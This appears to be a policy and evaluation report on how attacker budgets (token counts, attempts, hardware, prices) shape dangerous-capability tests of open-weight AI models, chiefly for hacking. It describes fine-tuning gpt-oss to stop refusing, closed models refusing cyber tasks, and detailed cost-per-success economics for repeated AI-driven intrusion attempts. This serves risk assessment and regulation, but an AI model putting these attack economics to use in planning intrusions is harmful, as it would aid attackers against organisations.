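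All the government tests also ran one model at a time. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) combined the results of two, V4 Pro and GLM 5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2. Both were tested on ten simulated break-in scenarios with budgets of 5 million and 25 million tokens. V4 Pro alone did worse than GLM 5.1, but the two models tended to succeed on different scenarios. Counting the better result on each scenario, the pair matched Claude Opus 4.7.

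The combination used twice as many tokens, 10 million and 50 million per scenario. Lebovic considers this fair because real users are limited by cost, and a full set of V4 Pro runs cost a small fraction of what a set with Opus 4.7 cost. But two runs of GLM 5.1 would also have solved more scenarios than one run. Showing that the gain comes from the difference between the models would require a comparison with two runs of each model alone, and ten scenarios are too few to measure a modest difference. Still, the strategy is realistic, because anyone who has downloaded both models can run them on the same target.

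## What resources developers and rule-makers assume an attacker has

Every test budget implies an attacker with certain resources, though evaluators seldom describe one. Of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 57 gave no cost limit and 34 did not state the number of attempts per task, so readers could not tell whose resources the tests resembled. OpenAI's researchers did describe an attacker in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, and then tried to do what that attacker would do. They ran this test before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025.

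### Millions for training, twelve attempts in use

OpenAI assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect data on harmful tasks, and has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful outputs. The attacker's computing budget is large, for example seven figures in dollars, but not large enough to build a comparable model from scratch. Wei estimates that the eight GPU-hours in the Princeton study cost at most $36, and even $1 million is about 28,000 times that.

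OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable. It then trained one version for biology, teaching it to use a web browser and training it on expert questions and laboratory protocols with deliberate errors. It trained another version for hacking on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

OpenAI tested whether either version reached the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below High. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the trained gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one and below it on the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, the two scored about the same. On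 hacking tests, gpt-oss scored below o3, and the specialist training made little difference. Neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

This reasoning depends on o3's rating. If o3 would have reached High with a larger budget, scoring below o3 would not show that gpt-oss was below High.

The budget for using the model was much smaller than the one for training it. OpenAI scored the hacking challenges by pass@12, so the attacker with a million dollars or more got 12 attempts at each. To estimate the effect of further attempts, OpenAI fitted a curve to its results:

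pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

With α = 1, this is the usual formula for independent attempts. A smaller α makes retries count for less. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on challenges from professional competitions. If α were 0.5, 367 attempts would be worth about 19 independent ones.

That number is rough. OpenAI interprets α as a sign of how similar the attempts are, but Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a mix of easy and hard challenges also flattens the curve, even if the attempts are independent. The formula also approaches 100% by design, so it cannot account for challenges the model will never solve.

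OpenAI considered 367 attempts feasible for well-resourced attackers working in isolation, for example by searching open-source code for flaws, but likely to deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. It had assumed a well-resourced attacker, who would have $27 for each of the 367 attempts after setting aside 1% of a $1 million training budget. The training budget and the 12 attempts therefore fit two different attackers, at least when the target can be reset.

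OpenAI also tried other ways of using more compute. On biology questions, it took the most common of several independent answers, which did not raise the scores. On hacking tasks, it had the model propose several next actions and choose one, which added at most four percentage points. Neither method uses an outside check, so the results don't show how much an attacker could gain from knowing when an attempt has worked. Longer runs may not have helped gpt-oss much either, since it predates the models that AISI found could make good use of very large budgets. The same test would be more likely to miss gains from longer runs in a 2026 model.

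The researchers acknowledged several other reasons they might have underestimated gpt-oss. Their training data was limited and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were basic and did not delegate work to sub-agents. They also did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. An attacker with the resources they assumed could have improved at least the training data and the scaffolds.

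### What official texts specify

The most relevant European text is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the chapter's Appendix 3.2 as requiring developers who sign the Code to use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers. The examples include adapting test-time compute (the computing a model uses during a task), rate limits, scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning.

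This principle is tied to a type of actor, and the developer has to translate it into a budget. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers lists flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as ways of adapting test-time compute. Under this principle, a developer could defend five attempts or several hundred, depending on the attacker it has in mind. Users of an open-weight model face no rate limits, so a test that imposes them clearly does not match the actor.

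The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary, and developers may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. The Act's obligations are binding, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission can start enforcing them. The safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", including those whose weights are published. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an earlier version, exempted some open-source models from its transparency section, but none with systemic risk.

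Developers' own frameworks are often more specific about the actor's skill. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. But someone who could not write an exploit can still pay for a thousand attempts by an agent that runs unattended, so limited skill doesn't imply a small budget. A novice can also download a version of an open-weight model that an expert has already modified. OpenAI notes that novices probably could not have assembled some of its training data themselves, so its results help estimate an upper bound on what a novice could achieve.

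Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on managing misuse risk is voluntary for all developers, including those who publish weights. California's SB 1047 would have been binding, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Under the bill, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model with its own responsible developer. Below that threshold, the original developer's duty to take reasonable care would have extended to the modified version.

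The attacker in OpenAI's test has a seven-figure budget, which is below SB 1047's $10 million threshold. A developer covered by the bill would therefore have had to consider such an attacker, whether or not it published the model's weights. However, the threshold counted only the computing used to modify the model, so even a million attempts with an unmodified model would not have counted toward it.

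Thresholds for original models have the same gap. Ord (2025), *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, lists thresholds of 10^25 training operations for the EU's systemic-risk category and 10^26 for SB 53, a California law passed in 2025. His example is a model trained with 10^24 operations that performs like one trained with 10^27 because its user uses 10,000 times as much computing on each task. This fits an estimate he cites, that a tenfold increase in computing during use can be worth a 3- to 10-fold increase in training, so four such increases would be worth an 81- to 10,000-fold increase. But Ord also cites evidence that the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases, so the extra computing may add less than this estimate implies.

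### The case for testing at an attacker's full budget

Ord concludes that regulators have to account for the compute a model uses when it runs as they assess its risk. He suggests that they could rely more on tests of specific capabilities, assuming "significant inference compute budgets". He argues that the EU could do this because the AI Act lets it classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. SB 53 does not give California that option.

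AISI already tests leading models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. McFadyen and colleagues explain that both ends of the range are useful because high-budget results show what well-resourced actors could achieve, while low-budget results show what people with less money could. In his 2026 talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown likewise proposed that preparedness frameworks account for "realistic high-compute use".

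It is hard to decide what resources are realistic. With enough attempts, even the tiny Pythia-160M solved more than half of a set of mathematics problems. A test with no limit on attempts would therefore classify many weak models as capable wherever success is easy to recognise, and would be of little use for deciding which models to release.

In *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, Tommaso Cerruti argues that evaluators should consider adversaries who spend rationally and should state the conditions under which a safety claim holds, according to a summary of the article. The target's value then limits the budget, because an attacker who cares only about money would stay away if a success cost more than the target was worth. At $10 per attempt and a success rate of 0.1%, a success costs $10,000 on average, which rules out a $2,000 target but not a $1 million one.

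This works well for theft and extortion. It is less helpful for attackers such as governments or terrorists, who may value success at far more than any market price. An evaluator still has to choose a budget for these attackers by judgement, but can at least report the success rate at several budgets.

Evaluators can also test until a larger budget no longer helps. They then don't need to know how much an attacker can spend, at least for that scaffold. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" this way, by checking whether a model can still solve new tasks when it gets more compute. But the method can't yet give an upper limit for the models and tasks that cause the most concern, since all ten models tested on AISI's cyber suite were still improving at 50 million tokens.

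Evaluators have limited budgets too. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that computing costs are rising sharply and that some testers get far less time with models before release than they used to. A developer with a few weeks and hundreds of tasks cannot give each task an attacker's full budget. AISI is therefore working on ways to forecast results at high budgets from runs with smaller ones. Until such forecasts are reliable, a sensible compromise is to reserve the largest budgets for the few tasks that would change the decision.

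### What a new model adds

The main alternative to a worst-case test is to ask how much a new model adds to what attackers already have. OpenAI gave this marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than it had for earlier releases. On most of its biology benchmarks, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the specialist training. OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

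If anything, the comparison overstated the risk that gpt-oss added. OpenAI did not give the rival open-weight models the same training or tools, so their worst-case performance was probably better than OpenAI measured. On the SecureBio tests, the trained gpt-oss was only about three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with browsing, and equal treatment might have narrowed that lead. This supports OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk, but it also means that the models already available posed a higher absolute risk than the test showed.

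Marginal risk seems to avoid the problem of choosing a budget, since both models can get the same one. But the size of the difference depends heavily on which budget that is. Suppose an existing model succeeds at a task in 0.1% of attempts and a new one in 1%, with independent attempts at the same price:

| Attempts | Existing model | New model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9 |
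| 12 | 1.2% | 11.4% | 10.2 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 53.9 |
| 367 | 30.7% | 97.5% | 66.8 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

The new model seems to add almost nothing with one attempt, but with a few hundred it turns an attack that usually fails into one that nearly always works. With 10,000 attempts the difference disappears again, because an attacker with that much money could already succeed with the old model. Whatever the number of attempts, the average cost of a success is ten times lower with the new model than with the old one. For targets that can be reset, this ratio therefore measures what the new model adds better than the difference in scores at any one budget. The comparison should also include other tools and human labour where these could do the same job.

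Small increments can also add up. If each release raises the success rate on a dangerous task by four percentage points over the best existing model, ten releases raise it by 40, even though each passed a test of marginal risk. For this reason, OpenAI's researchers advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of releases does not gradually reach a high or critical level.

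Supporters of the marginal approach can reply that if the tenth model were held back, attackers could still use the other nine and would keep nearly all of the capability, while researchers and defenders would lose a useful model. This argument is strong when an equivalent model is already public, but weaker when the new model makes a dangerous task affordable for the first time, even if its benchmark scores are only slightly higher.

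Ord points out that reliance on computing during use also makes open-weight models somewhat less attractive and less dangerous overall, because users have to pay for that computing themselves. The cost is a real obstacle to running a model on a large scale, but it matters much less to someone who needs only a few successes. Ord expects some risks that require only a few successes to increase, because more models could reach the required level.

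AISI notes that more people can afford large token budgets as the price per token falls. Published weights cannot be withdrawn, so a developer deciding whether to release them has to consider what attackers will be able to afford in later years. If the price of computing halved every year, an attack that cost $8,000 at release would cost $1,000 three years later with the same model.

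## What a given sum buys someone who runs the model himself

In July 2026, AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. One Opus run cost as much as 71 V4 Pro runs, although V4 Pro got less far in each.

These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, so its actual costs may have differed. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28. This comparison favors the weaker model in each pair because it excludes tasks where failed attempts would add to the cost.

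### How 100 million tokens can cost about a dollar

Nearly all the tokens in a long run are text the model has already read. Serving software can cache the model's intermediate results for that text and reuse them at the next step, so providers charge much less for cached input. At the V4 Pro prices CAISI quoted in May 2026, 100 million input tokens cost $174 without the cache and $1.45 with it.

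SemiAnalysis, a research firm that measures the performance of AI hardware, replayed real coding sessions to see what load agents put on a server. In its *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, the median call to a DeepSeek V4 model had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. For such an agent, the price of output hardly matters unless cached input is extremely cheap.

Zhang reported in May, in *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*, that DeepSeek would keep the model's price at a quarter of the original. At the discounted rates, AISI's $1.19 implies that 98 to 99% of the tokens came from the cache. In August, DeepSeek (2026) released a new version of the model and introduced separate peak and off-peak rates, listed in its *Models & Pricing*. The table applies each price list to a run with 98.7 million cached input tokens and 0.65 million each of uncached input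 and output tokens.

| V4 Pro prices per million tokens | Cached input | Uncached input | Output | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original price | $0.0145 | $1.74 | $3.48 | $4.82 |
| Discounted price | $0.0036 | $0.435 | $0.87 | $1.21 |
| From 16 August, off-peak | $0.022 | $0.66 | $1.98 | $3.89 |
| From 16 August, peak | $0.044 | $1.32 | $3.96 | $7.77 |

By mid-August, repeating AISI's $1.19 run cost three to six times as much, mainly because DeepSeek had raised the price of cached input at least sixfold.

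The scaffold also affects the price, because the server can reuse its results only up to the point where the new record first differs from the old one. If the scaffold puts the current time or a revised list of notes at the top of every call, the model has to process the whole record again each time. At the discounted rates, this would have raised the cost of the run from $1.21 to about $44.

### The cost of a solved hacking challenge

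A model with cheaper runs can still cost more per solved challenge if it succeeds less often. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on 39 Cybench challenges, with three attempts at each and a dollar cap on every attempt. It reports a cost per solved challenge of $1.16 for GPT-5.5, $1.45 for DeepSeek V4 Flash (a smaller relative of V4 Pro) and $3.78 for V4 Pro.

Those figures seem to divide the cost of all three attempts by the number of challenges solved in an average round. V4 Pro's total bill was $64.58, more than twice what 39 attempts could cost under its cap of $0.75. Dividing the total by the number of successful attempts, as Irregular does, gives about a third of the published cost:

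| Model | Cap per attempt | Success rate | Published cost per solved challenge | Cost per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| V4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | $1.45 | $0.48 |
| V4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | $1.03 | $0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | $3.18 | $1.06 |
| V4 Pro | $0.75 | 43.9% | $3.78 | $1.29 |

V4 Flash and GPT-5.5 cost about the same per success, with V4 Flash slightly cheaper under the $0.80 cap and slightly more expensive under the $2.10 cap. Under the higher cap, V4 Flash cost about a sixth as much per tool call but made about 145 calls per attempt, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5. A larger budget could still make up for lower efficiency, as the higher cap raised V4 Flash's success rate by ten percentage points. Both rows for V4 Flash come from the same runs, with the lower cap applied afterwards. Each additional success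 cost about $1.53, more than four times the average cost per success under the lower cap.

V4 Pro's result is harder to interpret because its cap was so low that it made only 21 tool calls per attempt. Kassianik and colleagues also calculated the open-weight models' costs from the average price of three hosting companies, and found that the share of input served from the cache varied between runs. V4 Pro might do much better with a higher cap and a host that caches reliably.

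Refusals mattered more than price for some closed models. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. Sol's success rate rose from 9% to 87% in a later test, after OpenAI verified the account, though Kassianik and colleagues caution that other conditions may also have changed. V4 Flash and V4 Pro never refused. Someone without a verified account may therefore be unable to get a closed model to do work that an open-weight model does for less than a dollar, even by paying more.

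Cybench is public and its challenges are short, so costs this low do not carry over to a 20-hour network attack. They also do not carry over to defence. When the agent had to search security logs to answer 31 questions about past intrusions, doubling V4 Flash's spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

### Hosted, rented and owned hardware

A hosting company is usually the cheapest way to make a few runs, because it spreads the cost of its hardware over many customers. But it can log their requests and close their accounts, so a user who wants to avoid this has to rent or own the hardware.

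V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. It uses only 49 billion of them for each token, which reduces computation, but the server has to hold all of them in memory. The model file takes up about 893 gigabytes, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. Spheron, a cloud provider, calculates that a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model and leave about 260 gigabytes for the cache. In Nvidia's H200 set-up, the cache holds roughly 3.1 million tokens, or the records of about 35 agents at the median length that SemiAnalysis measured. The serving software can move additional records to the server's ordinary memory.

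SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* puts the hourly price of a B200 GPU between $1.73 for the largest cloud companies and $2.60 at retail. At the retail price, eight B200s cost $20.80 an hour, or about $15,000 a month. A small customer may pay more, since the Princeton study's 2025 budget was up to $36 for eight GPU-hours on the older H100, or up to $4.50 an hour for each GPU.

The cost of a run on such a server depends mostly on how busy the server is. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* cites an AISI paper in which the best 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 took around 10 hours. If V4 Pro took as long, a user who rented eight B200s for a single run would pay $208, over a hundred times AISI's estimate. With 45 runs at once, the same ten hours would cost $4.60 per run.

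To finish those 45 runs in ten hours, each chip would have to process 15,600 tokens a second, nearly all of them from the cache. vLLM (2026) reports up to 130,000 for V4 Pro on agent sessions, so a well-tuned server should manage it, but an untuned one might not. Lambda, another cloud provider, measured 4,561 tokens a second for a whole B200 server. At that speed, the 45 runs would take more than 11 days and cost about $5,700, which is more than the same number of Opus runs would cost. Lambda's test exaggerates the problem, because a fifth of its tokens were output and its prompts probably shared little text that the server could cache.

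SemiAnalysis' measurements show that caching and sharing hardware among sessions reduce the cost per token. Serving V4 Pro on a B200 costs $0.30 per million tokens when each request is a single question. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* implies a cost of about $0.0075 for long agent sessions on the same chip, a fortieth as much. On a larger Nvidia system, the cost per million tokens rises from $0.010 with about 192 simultaneous sessions to $0.120 with about 6, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*. A run of 100 million tokens would therefore cost $1 with about 192 sessions and $12 with about 6, though each session gets faster responses when there are fewer.

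Getting the model to run takes little skill. The vLLM guide gives a single command that starts it on one server, and NVIDIA expects the download to take one and a half to three hours. Reaching the best speeds takes more skill, because the fastest set-ups spread the work over several servers and need careful network and memory settings. A user who wants only a few dozen runs can skip that work and pay more per run. Once the model is running, a larger token budget needs no further expertise. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59% and required no particular technical sophistication from the operator.

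Using a smaller model avoids much of the expense. V4 Flash takes up about 160 gigabytes, so two H200s can hold it. Someone who already has suitable hardware, such as an employee with access to idle company servers, pays little beyond electricity for another run. A dollar limit is therefore a poor guide to how many attempts that person will make.

### Forty-five runs with a 5% chance each

Suppose a run of 100 million tokens has a 5% chance of success against a resettable target. The chance that 45 independent runs include at least one success is 1 − 0.95^45, or about 90%. At AISI's July prices, those runs would cost:

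| Model | One run | 45 runs | Average spending when stopping at the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | $1.19 | $54 | $21 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $2,070 | $829 |
| Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | $3,825 | $1,531 |

A user who stops at the first success makes only 18 runs on average, so the average cost is much lower than the full sum. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices from August, 45 runs with V4 Pro would cost $175.

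The three models would not have the same chance of success. At the July prices, V4 Pro would need only a 0.13% chance per run to match the cost per success of GLM-5.2 with a 5% chance per run. AISI's ten runs with each model are far too few to distinguish a 0.13% chance from zero, so they can't show which model would be cheaper for a patient attacker.

The calculation also assumes that the 5% applies to the target in question. If it is an average over targets of unequal difficulty, the chance of success on that target can be far lower. In the earlier example, half the tasks in the suite were impossible, so 45 attempts at each task solved only about half the suite.

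If a target allows only one attempt, the attacker has a 5% chance of success and can't raise it by paying for more runs. Live networks are often close to this case, because the defenders may notice the first attempt. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which considers attacks by current models noisy and fairly easy to detect. But an attacker who doesn't care which organisation he breaks into can make one run against each of 45 similar ones. The chance of at least one break-in is again 90%, the expected number is 2.25, and the cost is the same as for 45 runs against one target. If the organisations warned each other, the later attacks would be less likely to succeed.

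Human help can be worth more than extra runs when each run is expensive. Suppose two hours of a specialist's time at $50 an hour raises a run's chance of success from 5% to 20%. With GLM-5.2, the cost per success falls from $920 to $730. With V4 Pro, at $1.19 a run, it rises from $24 to $506, so an attacker who can reset the target would spend less by retrying without the specialist. If the target allows only one attempt, the specialist is worth paying for with either model when success is worth more than $667, because the $100 adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success.

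Without a reliable verifier, someone has to check the results by hand. If each of the 45 runs ends with a claimed flaw that takes an hour to test, the checking costs $2,250 at the same wage. That is slightly more than the runs cost with GLM-5.2 and 42 times what they cost with V4 Pro. Cheap tokens then help little unless the checking can be automated.

### Budgets by kind of attacker

RAND, an American research organisation, has published a scale of attackers that gives a budget for each level. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces it from an earlier RAND report on the theft of AI models. Each budget is an upper limit for one operation. The last two columns show how many 100-million-token runs with GLM-5.2 the whole budget would buy at $46 each, and the chance of success each run would need for a 90% chance that at least one succeeds.

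| Level and example | People and time | Budget | Runs | Chance needed per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, hobbyist hacker | 1 person, several days | $1,000 | 21 | 10% |
| OC2, individual professional | 1 person, several weeks | $10,000 | 217 | 1.1% |
| OC3, major criminal group | 10 people, several months | $1 million | about 22,000 | 0.01% |
| OC4, leading state-sponsored group | 100 people, a year | $10 million | about 220,000 | 0.001% |
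| OC5, top priority of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | about 22 million | 0.00001% |

AISI's ten test runs of GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones cost about $460 at the advertised price. That is a very large budget for one task by the standards of published evaluations, but less than half of what the weakest attacker on RAND's scale can spend. OpenAI's assumed attacker, who has a seven-figure sum for training, is at the top of OC3 or above it. The Princeton study's $36 would not pay for a single GLM-5.2 run of this length.

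The larger numbers overestimate how many runs these groups would do. The budgets have to cover the whole operation, and wages for ten professionals could use up much of $1 million within several months. The formula also stops being informative at these levels. A group that has failed a thousand times has good reason to think its agent can't do the task, and would gain more from improving the agent or using its own experts than from another 20,000 identical runs.

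Each of RAND's levels also combines a budget with a degree of skill, but a capable agent can give an attacker more skill without a larger budget. An OC1 attacker whose agent can carry out a long attack by itself can attempt operations that used to require the staff of an OC2 or OC3 attacker.

### When another attempt is worth its price

An attacker who cares only about money should make another run as long as the added chance of success, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds the cost of the run. If each run has a known 5% chance of success, another run is worthwhile for any target worth more than $24 with V4 Pro, $920 with GLM-5.2 or $1,700 with Opus. Because the chance stays the same after every failure, an attacker for whom the first run is worthwhile should continue until a run succeeds or the money runs out.

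Real attackers don't know their chance of success in advance, and each failure lowers their estimate of it. Suppose a target is worth $5,000, and the attacker thinks it equally likely that success is impossible or that each run has a 10% chance. After 22 failures, the probability that success is possible has fallen from 50% to 9%, so the next run has a 0.9% chance of success and an expected gain of $45. A run with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so the attacker should stop, having spent $1,012.

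With V4 Pro at $1.19 per run and the same chances, the attacker should continue until 58 runs have failed, at a total cost of $69. The price is 39 times lower, but the attacker should make fewer than three times as many attempts. The probability of eventually succeeding against this target rises only from 45% to just under 50%, because an attacker who can succeed will usually do so within the first 22 runs. The low price matters more for the choice of targets, since someone paying $1.19 per run can profitably try many that are worth far less than $5,000.

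For an attack on a live system, the cost in this rule should include not only computing but also the risk of arrest and the risk that the defenders find and close the way in. Either risk may add far more than $46. For work on a private copy of a program, both risks are close to zero, so the price of tokens is a good approximation of the cost.

### The same weights in later years

The cost of running the same published weights can fall only through better hardware and serving software. The cost of a given level of capability also falls because developers release new models that do the same work more cheaply.

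Serving software can improve quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs*, from October 2026, shows that the cost of serving V4.1 Flash fell by 56% on one chip and 40% on another from results on the same hardware earlier that month. Such savings are probably largest soon after a model's release, while engineers are still adapting the software to it.

Upgrading hardware takes longer but can bring larger gains. Vaughan (2026) reports in *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* that the H200 can serve 2,594 agents per megawatt, the B300 21,053 and the GB300 61,354. The GB300, the newest of the three, serves about 24 times as many agents as the H200 for the same electricity. The saving in dollars is smaller, because newer chips cost more and electricity is only part of the bill.

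Advertised prices are a poor measure of either trend. DeepSeek cut V4 Pro's price to a quarter and then raised it again within months, while the cost of serving the model presumably changed much less. But the developer of an open-weight model can't raise its price very far, because customers can switch to another host or run the model themselves.

The price of a given capability has fallen faster. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That rate gives a 23-fold reduction over three years, on top of any gains from hardware. The estimate is for training language models, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of running them.

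The August version of V4 Pro has the same basic structure as the April preview, so a token should cost about the same to produce. The vLLM guide lists scores of 62.7 for the August version and 12.8 for the preview on DeepSWE, a software benchmark. If both use the same number of tokens per attempt, the cost per success on that benchmark fell by a factor of almost five in about four months, but only for users who switched to the new weights.

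The future cost of running today's models matters mainly if developers stop publishing better weights, for instance because they or governments decide that stronger models are too dangerous to publish. Otherwise, an attacker three years from now will probably use a newer model. If the cost of running GLM-5.2 halved every year, a run would cost $5.75 after three years, and the hobbyist's $1,000 would buy 174 runs instead of 21. On a task with a 1% chance of success per run, the chance of at least one success would rise from 19% to 83%.

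That projection assumes that the target doesn't change. Organisations that install updates will have fixed many of the flaws that the model could exploit when it was released, and the model will lack information about newer software unless its user supplies documentation or trains it further. Attacks on systems that nobody updates will still become cheaper every year.
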